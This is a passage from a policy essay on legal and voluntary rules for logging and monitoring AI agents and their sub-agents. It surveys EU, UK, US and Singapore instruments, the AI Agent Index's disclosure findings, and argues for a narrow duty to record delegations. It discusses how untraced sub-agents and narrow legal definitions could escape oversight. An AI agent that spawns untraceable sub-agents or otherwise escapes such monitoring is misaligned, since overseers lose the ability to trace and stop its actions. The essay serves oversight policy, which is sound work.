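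Evaluators working inside an AI company need to choose which records they read, alert someone with the power to stop a run, and publish findings that embarrass the company. If they couldn't publish such findings, the public would have to rely on the company's account of what they found. Evaluators inside the company would also learn little about agents that other businesses build on its models and connect to their own systems.

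### Advice written for agents

Governments have been readier to address AI agents by name in guidance than in law. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access and do, make specific people accountable, and keep monitoring the agent after deployment. It also recommends giving agents their own identities so that an organisation can trace their actions to someone responsible. This guidance suits systems with sub-agents better than anything in the EU's logging articles, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

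The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) have issued guidance titled *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. NIST, the American standards institute, began work on identity standards for agents in February 2026. Its standards are voluntary for businesses.

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, relies on customers rather than the state for enforcement. To be certified, a company must pass an audit, and the standard's requirements include keeping logs of what the AI system does. A hospital could refuse to buy an agent without the certificate. Such standards can change faster than legislation, but they reach only suppliers whose customers insist on them. A company selling a cheap agent to small shops might never be asked for a certificate.

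Advice can also gain legal weight indirectly. A buyer can write it into a contract, and a court may consider it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. If most banks gave each sub-agent an identity because official guidance recommended it, a bank that did not would have more difficulty defending that choice after a loss.

The table compares the main binding rules and groups the rest together.

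| Instrument | Who must act | What they record or report | Period or deadline | Who may see it | Sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers and deployers | Events relevant to risks, major changes and monitoring; serious incidents | Logs for at least six months; reports within two to 15 days | Authorities; provider and deployer for logs they control | Covered by interpretation |
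| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | AI Office and national authorities | No separate duty |
| FCA rules (in force) | Regulated firms and their senior managers | Major incidents, with near-misses to follow | Depends on the rule | FCA | Framework on delegated authority planned |
| California (in force) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | State emergency office | No separate duty |
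| New York (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours | State authorities | No separate duty |
| Advice, private standards and the White House accord | Organisations that choose to take part | Varies | No legal minimum | The organisation and any auditor it accepts | Agent identities in Singapore's framework |

### What developers disclose

Without a duty to publish, outsiders depend on what companies choose to reveal about their monitoring. The most systematic survey is the AI Agent Index, by a group of university researchers. Its 2025 edition, published in February 2026, covers 30 prominent agents, with 45 items of information on each drawn from public documents and correspondence with developers. The researchers found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about tests by outsiders for 23. Only four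 agents had a system card, a document on a system's abilities and risks, written for the agent itself and not just the underlying model.

A company may monitor its agents closely and publish nothing, so these counts measure disclosure, not practice. They also predate the incidents of 2026, after which OpenAI and Anthropic wrote much more about how they monitor their agents. Srikumar and Nguyen add that Google DeepMind published a plan in June for monitoring the internal agents that write its code. Google expects to need "increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them". These accounts come from a few of the richest developers and mostly concern agents those companies run themselves.

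A survey published by the Bank of England and the FCA on 26 October 2026 gives some evidence about ordinary users of AI. Of the 105 financial firms that answered it in full, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Controls on data before deployment were more common than ongoing monitoring. For the most important systems from outside suppliers, 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts. The sample covers only firms that took part, and banks are probably more careful about records than most businesses.

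### What the rules assume

The EU rules rely on somebody being able to obtain the relevant logs, understand them and act in time. Agents make all three harder. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that the data a bank would need to follow its agents is split among several companies that do not share it. Article 26 allows for this split by requiring each company to keep only the logs it controls. Even if every company in a chain complied fully, an investigator might still be unable to join their records.

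British rules make a bank answerable for its supplier's agent, but a bank that relies on its supplier's word may learn of a hidden sub-agent only if the supplier mentions it. This gives the bank a reason to demand better records in its next contract.

Technical standards could specify what a sufficient log must contain. European standards bodies are writing standards for the AI Act, and a company that follows a finished one will be presumed to comply. According to Data Protection Report, drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management were open for comment in May 2026, and most of the other standards were still in preparation. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties begin, so a company that waits for it before building its monitoring will have little time.

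Rules for individual companies also do not cover harms that build up across many companies. CIO Dive reports that Sheldon Mills, who led an FCA review of AI in consumer finance, expects risks to shift "from harm within a single firm towards system-wide harms". Under the EU Act, a provider analyses how its own system interacts with others, but nobody is responsible for combining these analyses.

### Whether to require records of sub-agents

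A legislature could close part of this gap by requiring companies to make a record whenever an agent they run starts or engages another agent. The record would show which agent did so, when, for what task, with what permissions and on whose authority. The company would have to keep the record for a fixed period and produce it for an authority that showed good reason.

Cost is a poor argument against such a duty. If each record took 500 bytes, a company that started a million sub-agents a day would produce about 183 gigabytes of records a year. At $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost about $44 a year. Writing the software would cost far more, but some coding agents already routinely record every delegation. The record would reveal less about people than a full transcript, although a list of tasks can still be sensitive.

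The best reason for a legal duty to keep records of agents and sub-agents is that nobody can create those records later. After an accident, a company cannot identify a sub-agent that ran for three minutes and left no trace, however carefully it reads its logs. The people who most need the records, such as a rejected applicant or a company that received a fraudulent order, have no contract under which to ask for them in advance. Each company also gains little from keeping good records unless the others in the chain do too. Voluntary standards are therefore badly suited to the problem, whereas a legal duty would hold every company to the same minimum.

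The most serious objection is that the duty would make companies record the wrong thing. A list of which agent started which would not have shown the assignments on OpenAI's message board or the shared file that led to the wrong pump order. Unless it also recorded what the agents decided, a company could keep accurate records of its sub-agents and still be unable to explain their failures.

A legal definition would make this worse. A law that counted only new instances of a model would let a developer avoid it by having one long-running agent switch between roles. Counting every request to a model would fill the records with calls that nobody would think of as delegation. People who run agents at home for fraud would ignore the law under either definition. Industry bodies generally prefer regulators to work from existing rules. UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, asks in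 its *Response to call for views* (2025) for discussion of how current frameworks apply to agents, though it also sees merit in revising some payment rules. The FCA's chief executive told Parliament in October 2026 that the regulator was not seeking new powers over AI. On this view, a bank that is responsible for every loss its agents cause will keep whatever records it needs, and a legislator is unlikely to know better than the bank which records to keep.

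This last argument is persuasive when the bank bears the loss and everyone knows whose agent caused it, but it fails when the record that would have linked the loss to the bank is missing. The objection about content is stronger, but it counts only against relying on these records to explain failures. A bare list of agents, times and owners is enough to find every sub-agent that has to stop and to establish which company is responsible for each one.

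A workable duty would therefore be narrow. It would apply to handoffs of work or authority, even to existing agents, so it would at least cover assignments like those on OpenAI's message board. It would start with uses that are already high-risk or that move substantial sums of money. When a handoff goes to an outside company, the duty would require that company's name but not a list of its sub-agents, which the outside company would record itself. The EU could add most of this through guidance on Articles 12 and 14, without a new law. A duty would be premature for agents that meet on the open web, because the companies involved do not yet have a common record format or an identifier that both sides trust.
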